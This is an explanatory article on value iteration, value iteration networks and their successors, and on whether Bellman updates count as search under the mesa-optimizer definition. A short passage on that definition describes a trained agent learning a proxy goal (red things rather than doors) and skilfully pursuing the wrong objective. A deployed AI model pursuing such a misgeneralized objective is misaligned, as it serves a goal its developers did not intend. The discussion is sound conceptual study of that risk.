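# Whether dynamic programming by repeated local Bellman updates counts as search

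## Value iteration and the dispute over the word "search"

Value iteration is an algorithm for finding the best way to act when each choice affects which choices come next. It is a form of dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing and reusing the answers to smaller ones. In *Planning and Optimization*, a lecture course at the University of Basel, Helmert and Röger (2020) credit the algorithm to Richard Bellman in 1957. It keeps one number for every situation an agent could be in, such as every square of a map, and repeatedly revises each number using those of neighbouring situations. Once the numbers stop changing, they give an optimal plan from any starting point.

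Value iteration never builds a tree of possible futures or writes out a complete plan to evaluate. This is unusual for a planning method, and people disagree about whether it searches for a plan at all. The disagreement matters somewhat for AI safety because a widely used definition of when a trained network is itself an "optimizer" depends on whether the network searches. A few neural networks, including value iteration networks and gated path-planning networks, perform this kind of computation internally, or something close to it.

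### States, values and the Bellman update

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) describes an MDP by its states s, its actions a, a reward R(s,a) for taking an action in a state, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Later rewards count for less because a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward one step away, γ² the reward two steps away, and so on. The value function V\* gives, for each state, the largest expected total discounted reward that any policy can obtain from there.

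Suppose someone already had the correct values for every state that one action can reach. The value of the present state would then follow from a single comparison. For each action, add the immediate reward to the discounted average value of where the action leads, and keep the highest result. The Bellman update is this comparison carried out with estimates in place of correct values:

$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V_n(s') \Big]$$

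Value iteration repeatedly sweeps through the states, applying the update to each one. The estimates converge to V\*. With γ below 1 and finite starting values, each sweep reduces the largest error in the table to at most γ times its previous value, so at γ = 0.9 about 22 sweeps are enough to cut it to a tenth. In practice, a program stops when the largest change in a sweep falls below a small threshold. In each state, it then takes the action that attained the maximum.

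Each update is local because it uses only the values of states that one action can reach. A reward fifty steps away has no effect on a state's value until enough sweeps have propagated it through the states in between.

Route planning usually works with costs, and often without chance. The maximum becomes a minimum, and a function f(s,a) gives the one state that follows:

$$V_{n+1}(s) = \min_a \big[ c(s,a) + V_n(f(s,a)) \big]$$

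Here c(s,a) is the cost of the action. LaValle's *Backward value iteration* (2020), part of an online textbook on planning, derives this formula from a definition that refers to whole plans. The derivation starts with the lowest total cost over all sequences of K actions and splits that minimum into an outer one over the first action and an inner one over the rest. The cost of the first action doesn't depend on later actions, so it moves outside the inner minimum. This leaves the lowest cost of a plan with K−1 actions from the next state, which the previous sweep has already computed and stored. The left side of the formula is therefore a minimum over complete plans, although the right side is computed by comparing single actions. Much of the argument about the word "search" is over whether to describe the algorithm by that minimum over plans or by the comparison of single actions.

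Tree search builds explicit branches of possible action sequences from a starting state, a process called tree expansion. A chess program, for example, starts from the current position, lists the legal moves and the replies to each, and continues to some depth. It scores the positions at the tips, passes the scores back towards the root, and plays the first move of the best line. As it passes the scores back, it takes the best over the available actions, much as a Bellman update does. But each branch stands for one particular sequence, and the same position can appear on many branches. Value iteration instead keeps a table with one entry per state, and doesn't use the starting state in its calculation.

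### A grid worked by hand

Take a 3×3 grid with walls in the middle and bottom cells of the middle column. The agent starts at the bottom left and has to reach the bottom right. It can try to move up, down, left or right at a cost of 1 per move, and a move into a wall or off the edge costs 1 and leaves it where it was. The only way round is over the top. There are seven open cells, and after enough sweeps they hold these costs to the goal:

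| Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | wall | 1 |
| 6 (start) | wall | 0 (goal) |

Value iteration starts with the goal at 0 and every other open cell at infinity. On the first sweep, only the cell above the goal has a neighbour with a finite value, so it becomes 1 + 0 = 1 and the other cells stay at infinity. On the second sweep, the top right cell becomes 2 because the cell beneath it is now 1. The finite values spread one cell per sweep, and the start becomes 6 on the sixth.

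| | Middle right | Top right | Top middle | Top left | Middle left | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Sweep 1 | 1 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Sweep 2 | 1 | 2 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Sweep 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Sweep 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Sweep 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | ∞ |
| Sweep 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

A seventh sweep changes nothing, which is how a program would find out that it had finished.

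After k sweeps, a cell holds the cost of the lowest-cost plan of at most k moves from that cell to the goal, or infinity if no such plan exists. The start cell still holds infinity after five sweeps because no plan of five moves or fewer reaches the goal from there. LaValle's *Optimal Plans of Unspecified Lengths* (2020) likewise states that running the sweeps for K stages optimizes over all plans of length K or less. This interpretation of the entries depends on the initial value of infinity. If every cell had begun at 0, the start cell would still have reached 6 on the sixth sweep, but it would have held 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on the earlier sweeps, and none of those is the cost of a route that exists.

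The table doesn't contain a route, but one is easy to recover from it. At the start, moving up costs 1 and leads to a cell with value 5, for a total of 6. The other three moves hit a wall or an edge, so they cost 1 and leave the agent in its current cell, which has value 6, for a total of 7. The agent therefore goes up. Repeating this comparison in each new cell gives the remaining moves, which are up, right, right, down and down.

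The one-cell-per-sweep pattern also depends on every update reading its values from the previous sweep. Helmert and Röger also describe an in-place version, which overwrites each value immediately so that later updates in the same sweep can use it. In this grid, the in-place version would fill in all six values in one sweep if it took the cells in order outwards from the goal, but it would still need six sweeps if it took them in the opposite order.

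### How much work each method does

The crudest way to solve the grid is to try every sequence of six moves. With four possible moves at each step, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences, and exactly one reaches the goal. LaValle (2020), in *Optimal Fixed-Length Plans*, uses this kind of enumeration as the baseline that dynamic programming improves on, since the number of sequences grows as the number of actions raised to the power of the plan's length. Value iteration evaluates each action in each state once per sweep, so six sweeps over six cells with four actions take 144 one-step evaluations. If the corridor were twice as long, with twelve cells to update and twelve moves to the goal, enumeration would involve more than 16 million sequences, while value iteration would take 576 evaluations.

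The figure of 4,096 is fair for blind enumeration but not for tree search in general. A tree search that never re-enters a visited cell has only one move available at each point in this corridor, so it would go straight from the start to the goal through seven cells.

Breadth-first search from the goal also visits seven cells, each once. *Wavefront propagation algorithms* (LaValle, 2020) describes the procedure for moves of equal cost. The goal forms the first wavefront, with value 0. Every cell one move away gets a 1 and joins the next wavefront, the unvisited neighbours of those cells get a 2, and so on until every reachable cell has a value. These values match the ones value iteration produced.

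The gap between seven visits and 144 evaluations comes from repetition. Six sweeps over six cells make 36 cell updates, and only six of those change a value. On the third sweep, the two cells nearest the goal already hold their final values and the three farthest have no neighbor with a finite value, so five of the six updates change nothing. LaValle (2020) notes in *Graph Search Methods* that in many problems value iteration spends most of its time on states whose best cost is already known or that values spreading from the goal have not yet reached.

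Repeating the updates makes the method more general. Helmert and Röger work through a larger grid in which moves out of some cells fail with probability 0.6. One corner cell is three moves from the goal, so counting steps outwards from the goal would give it a value of 3. Its expected cost is higher because each failed attempt to leave adds 1. The neighbour the agent is trying to reach has a value of 2, so the corner cell's value must satisfy V = 1 + 0.6V + 0.4 × 2, which gives 4.5. The sweeps approach that value, reaching 3.96 after five, 4.46 after ten and 4.50 after twenty. Because the cell's value depends partly on itself, the process no longer resembles a front passing over each cell once.

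### Why people disagree about the label

Navigating by a rule such as "move straight towards the goal" takes much less computation. The rule works in an open room, but in this grid the goal is directly to the right of the start, with a wall in between. An agent following the rule pushes against the wall forever, because the route to the goal begins with two moves up, neither of which brings it closer to the goal.

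People call a rule like this a heuristic, but the word has two meanings. In classical search, a heuristic is an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal, which a search algorithm uses to decide where to look next. The straight-line distance from the start, for example, is 2, while the true cost is 6. *Dynamic Programming*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes dynamic programming on a graph as building "the perfect heuristic function", an estimate with no error. AI safety researchers who call a network a "bag of heuristics" mean a collection of learned rules that map situations to actions without any planning. Value iteration produces a heuristic in the classical sense. Part of the dispute is whether a network that runs it could be a bag of heuristics.

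Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave the contrast between rules and planning its present form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies or similar options for those that do well by an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A trained model that meets this description is a mesa-optimizer. In their biological example, most organisms, such as plants, carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance, while humans also run goal-directed optimization in their brains and so can do things that are entirely new in evolutionary terms.

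They care about the difference because an optimizer can competently pursue the wrong objective. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent may learn to aim for doors or for red things, and it will behave the same way in training in either case. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent that aims for red things will navigate skilfully to the wrong place.

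On this definition, whether something is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs internally, so behaviour alone cannot settle the question. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but Hubinger and colleagues deny that it optimizes anything, because it runs no optimization algorithm. In the grid, an agent that had memorized "up, up, right, right, down, down" would act exactly like one that had run six sweeps, as long as the walls stayed in place. Testing on many mazes does not fully remove the doubt about which algorithm an agent runs, since, as Tamar and colleagues acknowledge, a reactive policy with enough training data and capacity could in principle map every task to its optimal policy.

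Whether value iteration counts therefore depends on its internal workings, and the answer is unclear from the wording of the definition. Hubinger and colleagues count planning algorithms as optimizers, and value iteration is a standard planning algorithm. But their reason is that planning algorithms search through possible plans and pick the good ones, and that step is hard to find in a table of numbers updated from their neighbours. Their own example of a neural network that optimizes, TreeQN, expands an explicit tree, so it doesn't raise this problem. Hubinger later told AXRP (2021), an interview podcast on AI safety research, that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define" and that the 2019 paper chose a "very mechanistic" definition. The underlying worry is about systems that push towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and Hubinger and colleagues write in a footnote that it is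 unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

Textbooks tend to call value iteration search, but they do not settle what it searches. In *Planning and Learning*, slides that accompany their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto call planning "a form of state-space search" and list dynamic programming among the planning methods. Helmert and Röger say that value iteration searches the space of state-values, whereas policy iteration, a related algorithm, searches over policies. *More Sophisticated Search*, from the same textbook as the remark about the perfect heuristic, places dynamic programming in a chapter on searching for solutions. This placement is weak evidence, since authors group methods by the problems they solve as well as by how they work. The 2019 list of things an optimizer searches through does not include states or tables of values, although the words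 "or similar" leave the list open.

There are three answers to whether value iteration is search. The first is that it is, because every update picks the best of several alternatives and the finished table takes account of every plan up to a given length. The second is that it is not, because the algorithm repeatedly applies a fixed local rule until a set of numbers settles, and never produces or scores a candidate plan. The third is that there is no sharp line between search and non-search, because tree search, breadth-first search and value iteration all build on the same kind of one-step comparison and differ in the order of the steps and in what they store.

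## How value iteration networks and gated path-planning networks plan

Ordinary value iteration requires known rewards and transition probabilities, which are unavailable in many tasks. A rover, for example, may have only a photograph of the ground it must cross. Tamar and colleagues designed the value iteration network (VIN) for such cases. It is a neural network with a built-in module structured like value iteration, and it learns the rewards and transitions from examples of good moves or by trial and error. Gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, can pass corrections back through a series of sweeps because each Bellman update only multiplies, adds and takes a maximum.

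### From a map to a move

In the simplest version, the network takes as input the agent's position and a map with two layers, one marking the obstacles and the other marking the goal. It then goes through five steps.

1. A small convolutional network turns the map into a reward map, with one number per cell. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across its input. At each cell it multiplies the numbers under the kernel by the weights and adds up the results.
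2. Another convolution reads the reward map and the current value map, and produces several new maps, called channels. Each channel stands for one action, and its entry at a cell is an estimate of how good that action would be there.
3. At each cell, the network keeps the highest entry across the channels. These maxima form the new value map.
4. The network repeats steps 2 and 3 K times, using the same weights every time.
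5. The network takes the channel entries at the agent's position and passes them to a small final layer, which gives a probability for each move. This layer is a reactive policy, meaning that it maps its input straight to an action without any planning of its own.

Steps 2 and 3 make up the update. For the cell at position (x,y), with i and j running over the nine positions of a 3×3 kernel, it is:

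$$Q^{(k)}_a(x,y) = \sum_{i,j} \Big[ W^R_{a,i,j}\, R(x-i,y-j) + W^V_{a,i,j}\, V^{(k-1)}(x-i,y-j) \Big]$$

$$V^{(k)}(x,y) = \max_a Q^{(k)}_a(x,y)$$

Each part has a counterpart in the Bellman update:

| Bellman update | VIN |
|---|---|
| State s | Cell (x,y) |
| Action a | Channel a |
| Immediate reward R(s,a) | Reward map, weighted by W^R |
| Discounted transition probability γP(s′\|s,a) | Kernel weights W^V |
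| Sum over next states s′ | Sum over the nine cells under the kernel |
| Maximum over actions | Maximum over channels |
| One sweep | One iteration of the loop |

If γ is 0.9, for example, the channel for moving right should have a weight of 0.9 on the right-hand neighbour and 0 on the other eight cells. Tamar and colleagues started from weights of this kind in one experiment where they had few training maps. In general, though, the weights don't have to be probabilities, or even positive, and the channels don't have to correspond to real moves. The grid-world VIN had ten channels for an agent with eight moves, and its final layer learned to map the channels to the moves. The architecture can therefore carry out value iteration, but training could also lead it to compute something else.

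Even ideal weights would not exactly reproduce value iteration on a maze, because a convolution uses the same kernel at every cell and so cannot represent a move that works in the open but fails next to a wall. In the 3×3 grid worked through earlier, moving right from the top left cell takes the agent to the next cell, while moving right from the start leaves it where it was. The trained VIN compensated through its reward map, which was strongly negative at obstacles, strongly positive at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else. In effect, the network plans as if the agent could walk through walls but received a large penalty for doing so.

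### How far information travels

A 3×3 kernel covers a cell and its immediate neighbours, so information about the goal moves at most one cell per iteration, as in ordinary value iteration. It therefore takes at least L iterations to reach a cell L steps from the goal. Tamar and colleagues set the number of iterations, K, to 10 for 8×8 maps, 20 for 16×16 maps and 36 for 28×28 maps.

With K = 3, ordinary value iteration on the 3×3 grid would stop at the third sweep in the earlier table. An agent in the top middle cell could follow the values to the goal, but all four moves from the start cell would still have the same value, infinity.

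A VIN can fail in a different way on the same grid, because its walls are high-cost cells instead of impassable ones. Suppose entering a wall cell costs 20 and every other move costs 1. The route straight through the wall then reaches the goal in two moves, at a total cost of 21. By the second iteration, this is the best route found from the start cell, so the recommended move is to the right, into the wall. The recommendation doesn't change until the sixth iteration, when the values first account for the route over the top, which costs 6. So at K = 3 the start cell has information about the goal, but it leads to the wrong move.

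The size of the penalty matters too. If the penalty for entering a wall were only 4, the route through it would have a total penalty of 5, and no number of iterations would make the agent go round the wall.

More iterations extend the range, but they also make the network deeper and slower. As an alternative, Tamar and colleagues tried a hierarchical VIN, which first runs value iteration on a copy of the map at half the resolution, then gives the resulting values to a full-size module as an extra input. On 28×28 maps, this cut K from 36 to 16 and raised the success rate from 97% to 98.1%. On the two smaller map sizes, the success rate fell by 0.3 percentage points.

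### The tests against reactive networks

Tamar and colleagues tested whether a network with a planning module would handle unfamiliar maps better than one without. For each map size, they generated 5,000 grids with random obstacles and computed seven shortest paths on each grid between random starts and goals. They trained the networks to imitate the moves along these paths. Each network then steered an agent across new maps, and a run counted as a success if the agent reached the goal without hitting an obstacle.

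The VIN's two baselines were reactive networks. One was a standard convolutional network with five convolutional layers. The other was a fully convolutional network whose first-layer filters spanned the whole map, so information about the goal could reach every cell at once.

| Map size | VIN | Convolutional network | Fully convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
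| 16×16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28×28 | 97% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

All three did well on small maps, but the gap between them widened as the maps grew. The fully convolutional network's filters covered the entire map, so limited range can't explain its result.

On the largest maps, the fully convolutional network disagreed with the expert's move 9% of the time and the VIN 11% of the time, but the VIN reached the goal far more often. Tamar and colleagues conclude that the VIN's errors fall on less important parts of the route. Some disagreements are harmless, because a grid often has several equally short routes and the expert follows only one. A reactive network can get most of the easy moves right and still fail at a corner where the route has to turn away from the goal.

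The test maps were new but matched the training maps in size and kind of obstacle, and the researchers chose K to suit each size. The experiment therefore shows that the VIN generalizes to new layouts, but not that it can handle longer plans than those it trained on.

The VIN also did better than the convolutional network when both learned by trial and error, without expert paths to copy. On 16×16 maps, the VIN reached the goal in 82.5% of tests and the convolutional network in 33.1%, although the convolutional network had twice as many training iterations.

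Another experiment used overhead photographs of Mars. Each 128×128-pixel image covered a 16×16 grid, and a cell counted as an obstacle if the ground in it sloped by 10 degrees or more. The slopes came from an elevation database that the VIN was not given, so it had to learn which terrain to avoid from only the photographs and examples of shortest paths. It succeeded on 84.8% of routes. For comparison, an exact planner succeeded on 90.3% using an obstacle map produced by a classifier that had been trained on the true obstacle labels. Most of the planner's failures come from the difficulty of detecting slopes in a photograph, since it makes no mistakes on the map it gets.

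A web navigation test gives a better idea of when planning helps. The agent had to follow links through a simplified Wikipedia to a page described by a short query, and the VIN planned on a reduced graph containing under 3% of the pages. When the agent started from the root page, the VIN completed 1,030 of 2,000 queries and a reactive policy completed 1,025. The encyclopedia is organized as a tree of categories, so following the most relevant link from the top usually works. From random starting pages, the VIN completed 346 of 4,000 queries and the reactive policy completed 304, a small gain for the VIN, with both policies failing on more than 90% of queries. From these pages the agent may first have to go back towards the root, away from pages that resemble the query, a difficulty similar to the detour over the top in the 3×3 grid.

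### Gated path-planning networks

In *Gated Path Planning Networks*, Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018) asked whether a planning module needs to resemble value iteration this closely. VINs had proved hard to train. Their performance could swing widely from one pass through the training data to the next, and it depended on the random initial weights.

Lee and colleagues described the VIN as a recurrent network, one that applies the same update to a stored state again and again. Every cell stores a state, which happens to be a single number, and the update combines it with the states of the neighbours. What is unusual is the maximum over channels, where most recurrent networks have a smoother function. The gated path-planning network (GPPN) replaces it with a long short-term memory (LSTM) update, a standard design from 1997:

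$$h^{(k)}_{x,y},\; c^{(k)}_{x,y} = \mathrm{LSTM}\Big( \sum_a \big[ W^R_a R_{[x,y,F]} + W^h_a h^{(k-1)}_{[x,y,F]} \big],\; c^{(k-1)}_{x,y} \Big)$$

The subscript [x,y,F] means the patch of F×F cells centred on (x,y). The vector h is the part of a cell's state that its neighbours can read, and c is a memory that only the cell uses. The LSTM's gates are learned functions with outputs between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new input to add, and how much of the result to pass on.

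Like the VIN, the GPPN updates each cell using only a patch around it, repeats the update K times, and uses the same weights at every cell and in every iteration. But its equation sums over a where the VIN takes a maximum, so no step picks the best of several actions. Each cell also holds a vector h instead of a single number that could be its value. In the main experiments, h had 150 components, and training determined how the network used them.

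Lee and colleagues tested a slightly simpler version of the equation. They dropped the reward term from the repeated update, so the maze enters only through the initial state. They also used the convolution to compress each cell's neighbourhood into one number before passing it to the LSTM. Each cell therefore stores many numbers but receives only one from its surroundings at each iteration.

The GPPN trained more reliably than the VIN and usually scored higher. It also worked well with large kernels, which increase the range because an F×F kernel carries information (F−1)/2 cells per iteration. In 15×15 mazes where the agent could move in four directions, a GPPN with K = 5 and a 3×3 kernel found an optimal path from 66.2% of cells. With the same K and an 11×11 kernel, which carries information five cells per iteration, it found one from 93.0%. An update with the larger kernel is less clearly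 local, since it covers a patch of 121 cells in a maze of 225.

The VIN's results with a 3×3 kernel also vary with K. It found optimal paths from 55.6% of cells at K = 5, 93.4% at K = 20 and 71.2% at K = 30. Extra sweeps do no harm in exact value iteration, so the drop at K = 30 more likely reflects the difficulty of training a deeper VIN than a limit on planning.

### Larger mazes and longer plans

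These results date from 2016 and 2018, and later networks plan over much greater distances. Some of the progress came from representing walls differently. Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues (2018) observed in *Value Propagation Networks* that a wall penalty learned on small maps can fail on large ones, because the way round an obstacle gets longer while the penalty stays the same. The same problem arose in the 3×3 grid when the penalty for entering a wall was only 4.

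Their solution gives every cell its own propagation parameter p between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the map. In the more successful of their two designs, MVProp, the update is:

$$v^{(k)}_{x,y} = \max\Big( v^{(k-1)}_{x,y},\; \max_{(x',y')} \big[ r_{x,y} + p_{x,y}\,(v^{(k-1)}_{x',y'} - r_{x,y}) \big] \Big)$$

The inner maximum is over the cell's neighbours (x′,y′), and r is the cell's reward. Suppose the goal has a reward of 1 and all other cells have 0, with p = 0.9 in open cells and p = 0 in walls. Each open cell then takes 0.9 times the value of its best neighbour, and walls stay at 0, so no value passes through them. In the 3×3 grid with four moves, the start cell would stay at 0 for five iterations and reach 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, on the sixth. The agent moves to the neighbour with the highest value.

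Nardelli and colleagues trained their networks by reinforcement learning and tested them on maps of up to 64×64 cells. At that size, MVProp reached the goal on 100% of maps, averaged over five training runs, while the VIN reached it on 4.0%. Even on the 16×16 maps from the original VIN paper, the VIN reached the goal on only 63.6% when trained this way, compared with 99.3% when trained to imitate shortest paths. Part of the gap between MVProp and the VIN is therefore due to how poorly the VIN learned from rewards alone.

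Depth also made VINs hard to train. With a 3×3 kernel, a plan of a thousand steps needs about a thousand iterations, and the training signal tends to shrink or grow out of control as it passes back through so many layers. In *Highway Value Iteration Networks*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) added skip connections, which carry information past many layers at once, and could train VINs of up to 300 layers.

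Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) made the largest increase in depth. In *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, they trained a dynamic transition VIN (DT-VIN) with 5,000 layers. DT-VIN computes a separate transition kernel for each cell from the surrounding patch of maze, so moving right can have different effects in the open and beside a wall. The weights in each kernel are positive and sum to one, like probabilities. With four latent actions and 3×3 kernels, the part of the network that produces all the transitions has only 4 × 3⁴ = 324 weights, regardless of the number of layers that follow.

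DT-VIN also uses a different training signal. If a maze has a shortest path of 50 steps, value iteration should find the answer by the fiftieth iteration. Wang and colleagues therefore check the network's answer at regular intervals from that layer onwards, as well as at the end. This corrects the early layers much more directly. After training, they use only the last layer's output.

They compared DT-VIN with the earlier networks on mazes grouped by the length of the shortest path, taking the best depth for each network. A run was successful if the agent reached the goal within as many steps as the maze has cells. The figures are success rates in percent:

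| Maze and shortest path | VIN | GPPN | Highway VIN | DT-VIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35×35, 1–100 steps | 68.4 | 95.7 | 90.7 | 100.0 |
| 35×35, 100–200 steps | 0.0 | 0.4 | 65.5 | 100.0 |
| 35×35, 200–300 steps | 0.0 | 0.0 | 54.4 | 99.8 |
| 100×100, 1–600 steps | 45.1 | 75.7 | 69.1 | 100.0 |
| 100×100, 600–1,200 steps | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.6 |
| 100×100, 1,200–1,800 steps | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |

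The 35×35 results show that a large K is necessary but not enough. Wang and colleagues tried every network at depths of up to 600 layers on these mazes. This gave the VIN ample iterations for a 200-step path, but it never reached the goal on paths longer than 100 steps. When they removed only the cell-specific kernels from DT-VIN, its performance fell sharply. On paths of around 300 steps, DT-VIN did much better with the full 600 layers than with fewer.

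In the conference version of the paper, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) added tests on continuous control and on navigation for a lunar rover.

*Information-Based Value Iteration Networks for Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to agents that don't know their own position, or don't know which of several places holds the goal. Its network, VI²N, runs value iteration over single states first, then over pairs of states that the agent might be in. A pair starts with the average of its two states' values if an observation could tell them apart, and with the lowest possible reward otherwise. The pairwise sweeps then spread value outwards from the distinguishable pairs, so the agent has a reason to go where it can find out which state it is in.

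In one test, the agent had a 10×10 grid with four possible goals and a landmark that revealed the real one. VI²N succeeded 95% of the time, against 51% for QMDP-Net, an earlier VIN-style network that plans as if all uncertainty will vanish after one step. On 20×20 grids, the success rates were 79% and 27%. The number of iterations also limited VI²N. Its 95% success rate on the 10×10 grid took 40 iterations over states and 20 over pairs, and with five of each the rate fell to 58%. These grids are much smaller than DT-VIN's mazes, partly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of states.

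A network can also use the Bellman update in training and then choose its moves without running any sweeps. Han, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Compact Bellman-Grounded Cognitive Maps for Cost-Aware Navigation*, trained a network on a single fixed grid in which some moves cost more than others. During training, the target score for a move is its cost plus the network's current estimate of the best score available from the next cell. After training, the network scores each neighbouring cell directly for whatever goal the user sets, and the agent moves to the best one, preferring cells it hasn't visited.

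On a grid of 1,600 cells with the widest range of costs, this method always reached the goal, by routes that cost about 5% more than the optimum. On a grid of 3,600 cells, the excess rose to 12.4%. Without its memory of visited cells, the agent sometimes went in circles and reached the goal only 84% of the time on the 1,600-cell grid. A VIN repeats its updates for each new map, so one set of weights can be used on mazes that were not in its training data. The network that Han and colleagues trained encodes the costs of a single grid, and it can handle new goals on that grid without retraining.

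## The case that Bellman updates are search

Most of these networks repeat some version of the Bellman update, so if value iteration is search, a network that carries it out faithfully is searching too. The most direct argument that value iteration is search compares it with building a tree of every possible future and picking the best branch, which everyone calls search.

### Sweeps and trees give the same values

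Expectimax finds the value of a state by brute force. It builds a complete tree k moves deep and looks up each state at the tips in a table of initial estimates, V₀. It then works back to the root, averaging over the possible outcomes of each action and keeping the best action at each state.

Let Tₖ(s) be the value that a tree of depth k gives to the state s at its root, and let Vₖ(s) be the value of s after k sweeps of value iteration from the same V₀. The two are equal for every state and every depth. The proof is by induction:

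1. A tree of depth 0 is a single tip, so T₀(s) = V₀(s).
2. Suppose that Tₖ(s) = Vₖ(s) for every state s. In a tree of depth k+1, the part below any state s′ one move from the root is a complete tree of depth k. Working back from the tips therefore gives s′ the value Tₖ(s′), which equals Vₖ(s′).
3. The last step, from these states to the root, is a Bellman update:

$$T_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, T_k(s') \Big] = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V_k(s') \Big] = V_{k+1}(s)$$

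Some courses introduce value iteration as a fix for problems with tree search. Hajishirzi (2019), in *Markov Decision Processes*, slides for an artificial intelligence course at the University of Washington, starts from the search tree of a small racing game. Expectimax repeats work on this tree because the same states recur, and it never finishes because the tree is infinite. The slides derive value iteration by fixing both problems. They compute each quantity only once, and they limit the depth and then increase it until the values barely change, which works because rewards deep in the tree hardly matter when γ is below 1.

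The tree search and the Bellman sweeps match in their intermediate results as well as their outputs, and equal outputs alone wouldn't make them the same algorithm. Wherever a state appears in the tree with j moves left below it, its value equals the table's entry for that state after sweep j. The in-place version is an exception, since its entries correspond to trees in which some branches are deeper than others.

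The initial table V₀ has the same role as the scoring rule that a chess program applies at the tips of its tree. In the 3×3 grid, suppose each cell begins with its distance to the goal if there were no walls, which is 2 moves for the start. The start cell then holds 3, 4, 5 and 6 after the first four sweeps, so it reaches its true distance two sweeps earlier than before. A tree search of depth 4 with the same estimates at its tips also returns 6. One branch with this score is up, up, right, right, which takes 4 moves and ends two moves from the goal. Pushing against the wall four times also scores 6, because it uses 4 moves and leaves the agent in a cell with an estimate of 2. One more level of the tree, or one more sweep, is enough to show that going up is better.

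### Solving each subproblem once

Value iteration takes far less computation than searching the full tree. A tree of depth K with b branches at every node has bᴷ leaves, while value iteration takes K × states × actions evaluations. For a 28×28 map with eight moves and K = 36, that is about 3 × 10³² leaves compared with at most 225,792 evaluations.

A tree search can make almost the same saving as value iteration if it stores its results, a technique called memoization. Before it expands a state with a certain number of moves left, it checks whether it has already solved that subproblem and, if so, reuses the answer. The saving alone therefore doesn't show that value iteration is doing something quite different from tree search.

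In the 3×3 grid, a search of depth 6 from the start meets one cell with six moves left, two cells with five left, three with four left, and so on up to six cells with one move left. That makes 21 subproblems with four actions each, or 84 evaluations. All three methods find a cost of 6:

| Method | One-step evaluations |
|---|---|
| Full tree of depth 6 | 5,460 |
| The same tree search with stored results | 84 |
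| Six sweeps of value iteration | 144 |

Value iteration does more work than the search with stored results because it also solves subproblems that can't arise from this start. For example, it finds the best plan for the cell next to the goal with five moves left, but an agent with five moves left has made only one move from the start and can't have reached that cell.

Van Melkebeek (2026), in *From Dynamic Programs to Greedy Algorithms*, describes two forms of dynamic programming. One works from the top down, calling itself on smaller problems and storing the answers. The other fills in a table from the bottom up, then reads off the decisions in a second pass. On this account, value iteration and tree search with stored results solve overlapping sets of subproblems in different orders.

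Bonet and Hansen, in *Heuristic Search for Planning under Uncertainty*, make a similar point about IDA\*, an algorithm that explores a tree and uses estimates of the remaining cost to cut off branches. They don't count basic IDA\* as dynamic programming, because it doesn't store the results of subproblems, but they do count IDA\* with a transposition table, which stores those results. It would be odd if adding the table stopped IDA\* from being search. So an algorithm can be both search and dynamic programming, and value iteration isn't ruled out as search just because it stores results instead of growing a tree.

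The saving depends on having many more paths than states. Bonet and Hansen give the example of Rubik's Cube, which has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ states. Even one sweep over all of them is impractical, while a search tree covering the next few turns from one position is small. Value iteration is therefore a poor choice for a huge state space with a single starting point.

### Dijkstra's algorithm as selective value iteration

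A second argument is that value iteration is closely related to algorithms that people readily call search, such as Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes. In *Dijkstra Revisited*, LaValle (2020) treats Dijkstra's algorithm as a variant of a general forward search and shows how to derive it from value iteration by considering which values can still change.

LaValle measures costs from the start, but the same reasoning works for costs to the goal. As the 3×3 grid showed, value iteration wastes many updates on states that already have their final values or for which it has not yet found a route to the goal. Dijkstra's algorithm keeps a list, called a queue, of the states whose finite values a better route might still lower, and ignores the rest.

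The algorithm also needs a rule for choosing from the queue. If no cost is negative, the lowest value in the queue must already be final. Any other route from that state to the goal would have to go through another state in the queue, and the cost from there is at least as high. The algorithm can therefore choose the state with the lowest value, use it to improve the values of states that lead to it, and never update that state again.

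Suppose place A has a road to the goal that costs 5 and a road to place B that costs 1, and B has a road to the goal that costs 2. The first sweep of value iteration gives A a value of 5 and B a value of 2. The second lowers A to 3, using the route through B, and the third changes nothing. Dijkstra's algorithm also begins with 5 for A and 2 for B. It makes B's value final because 2 is the lowest, lowers A to 1 + 2 = 3, and then makes A's value final. It examines each of the three roads once, while value iteration examines each three times.

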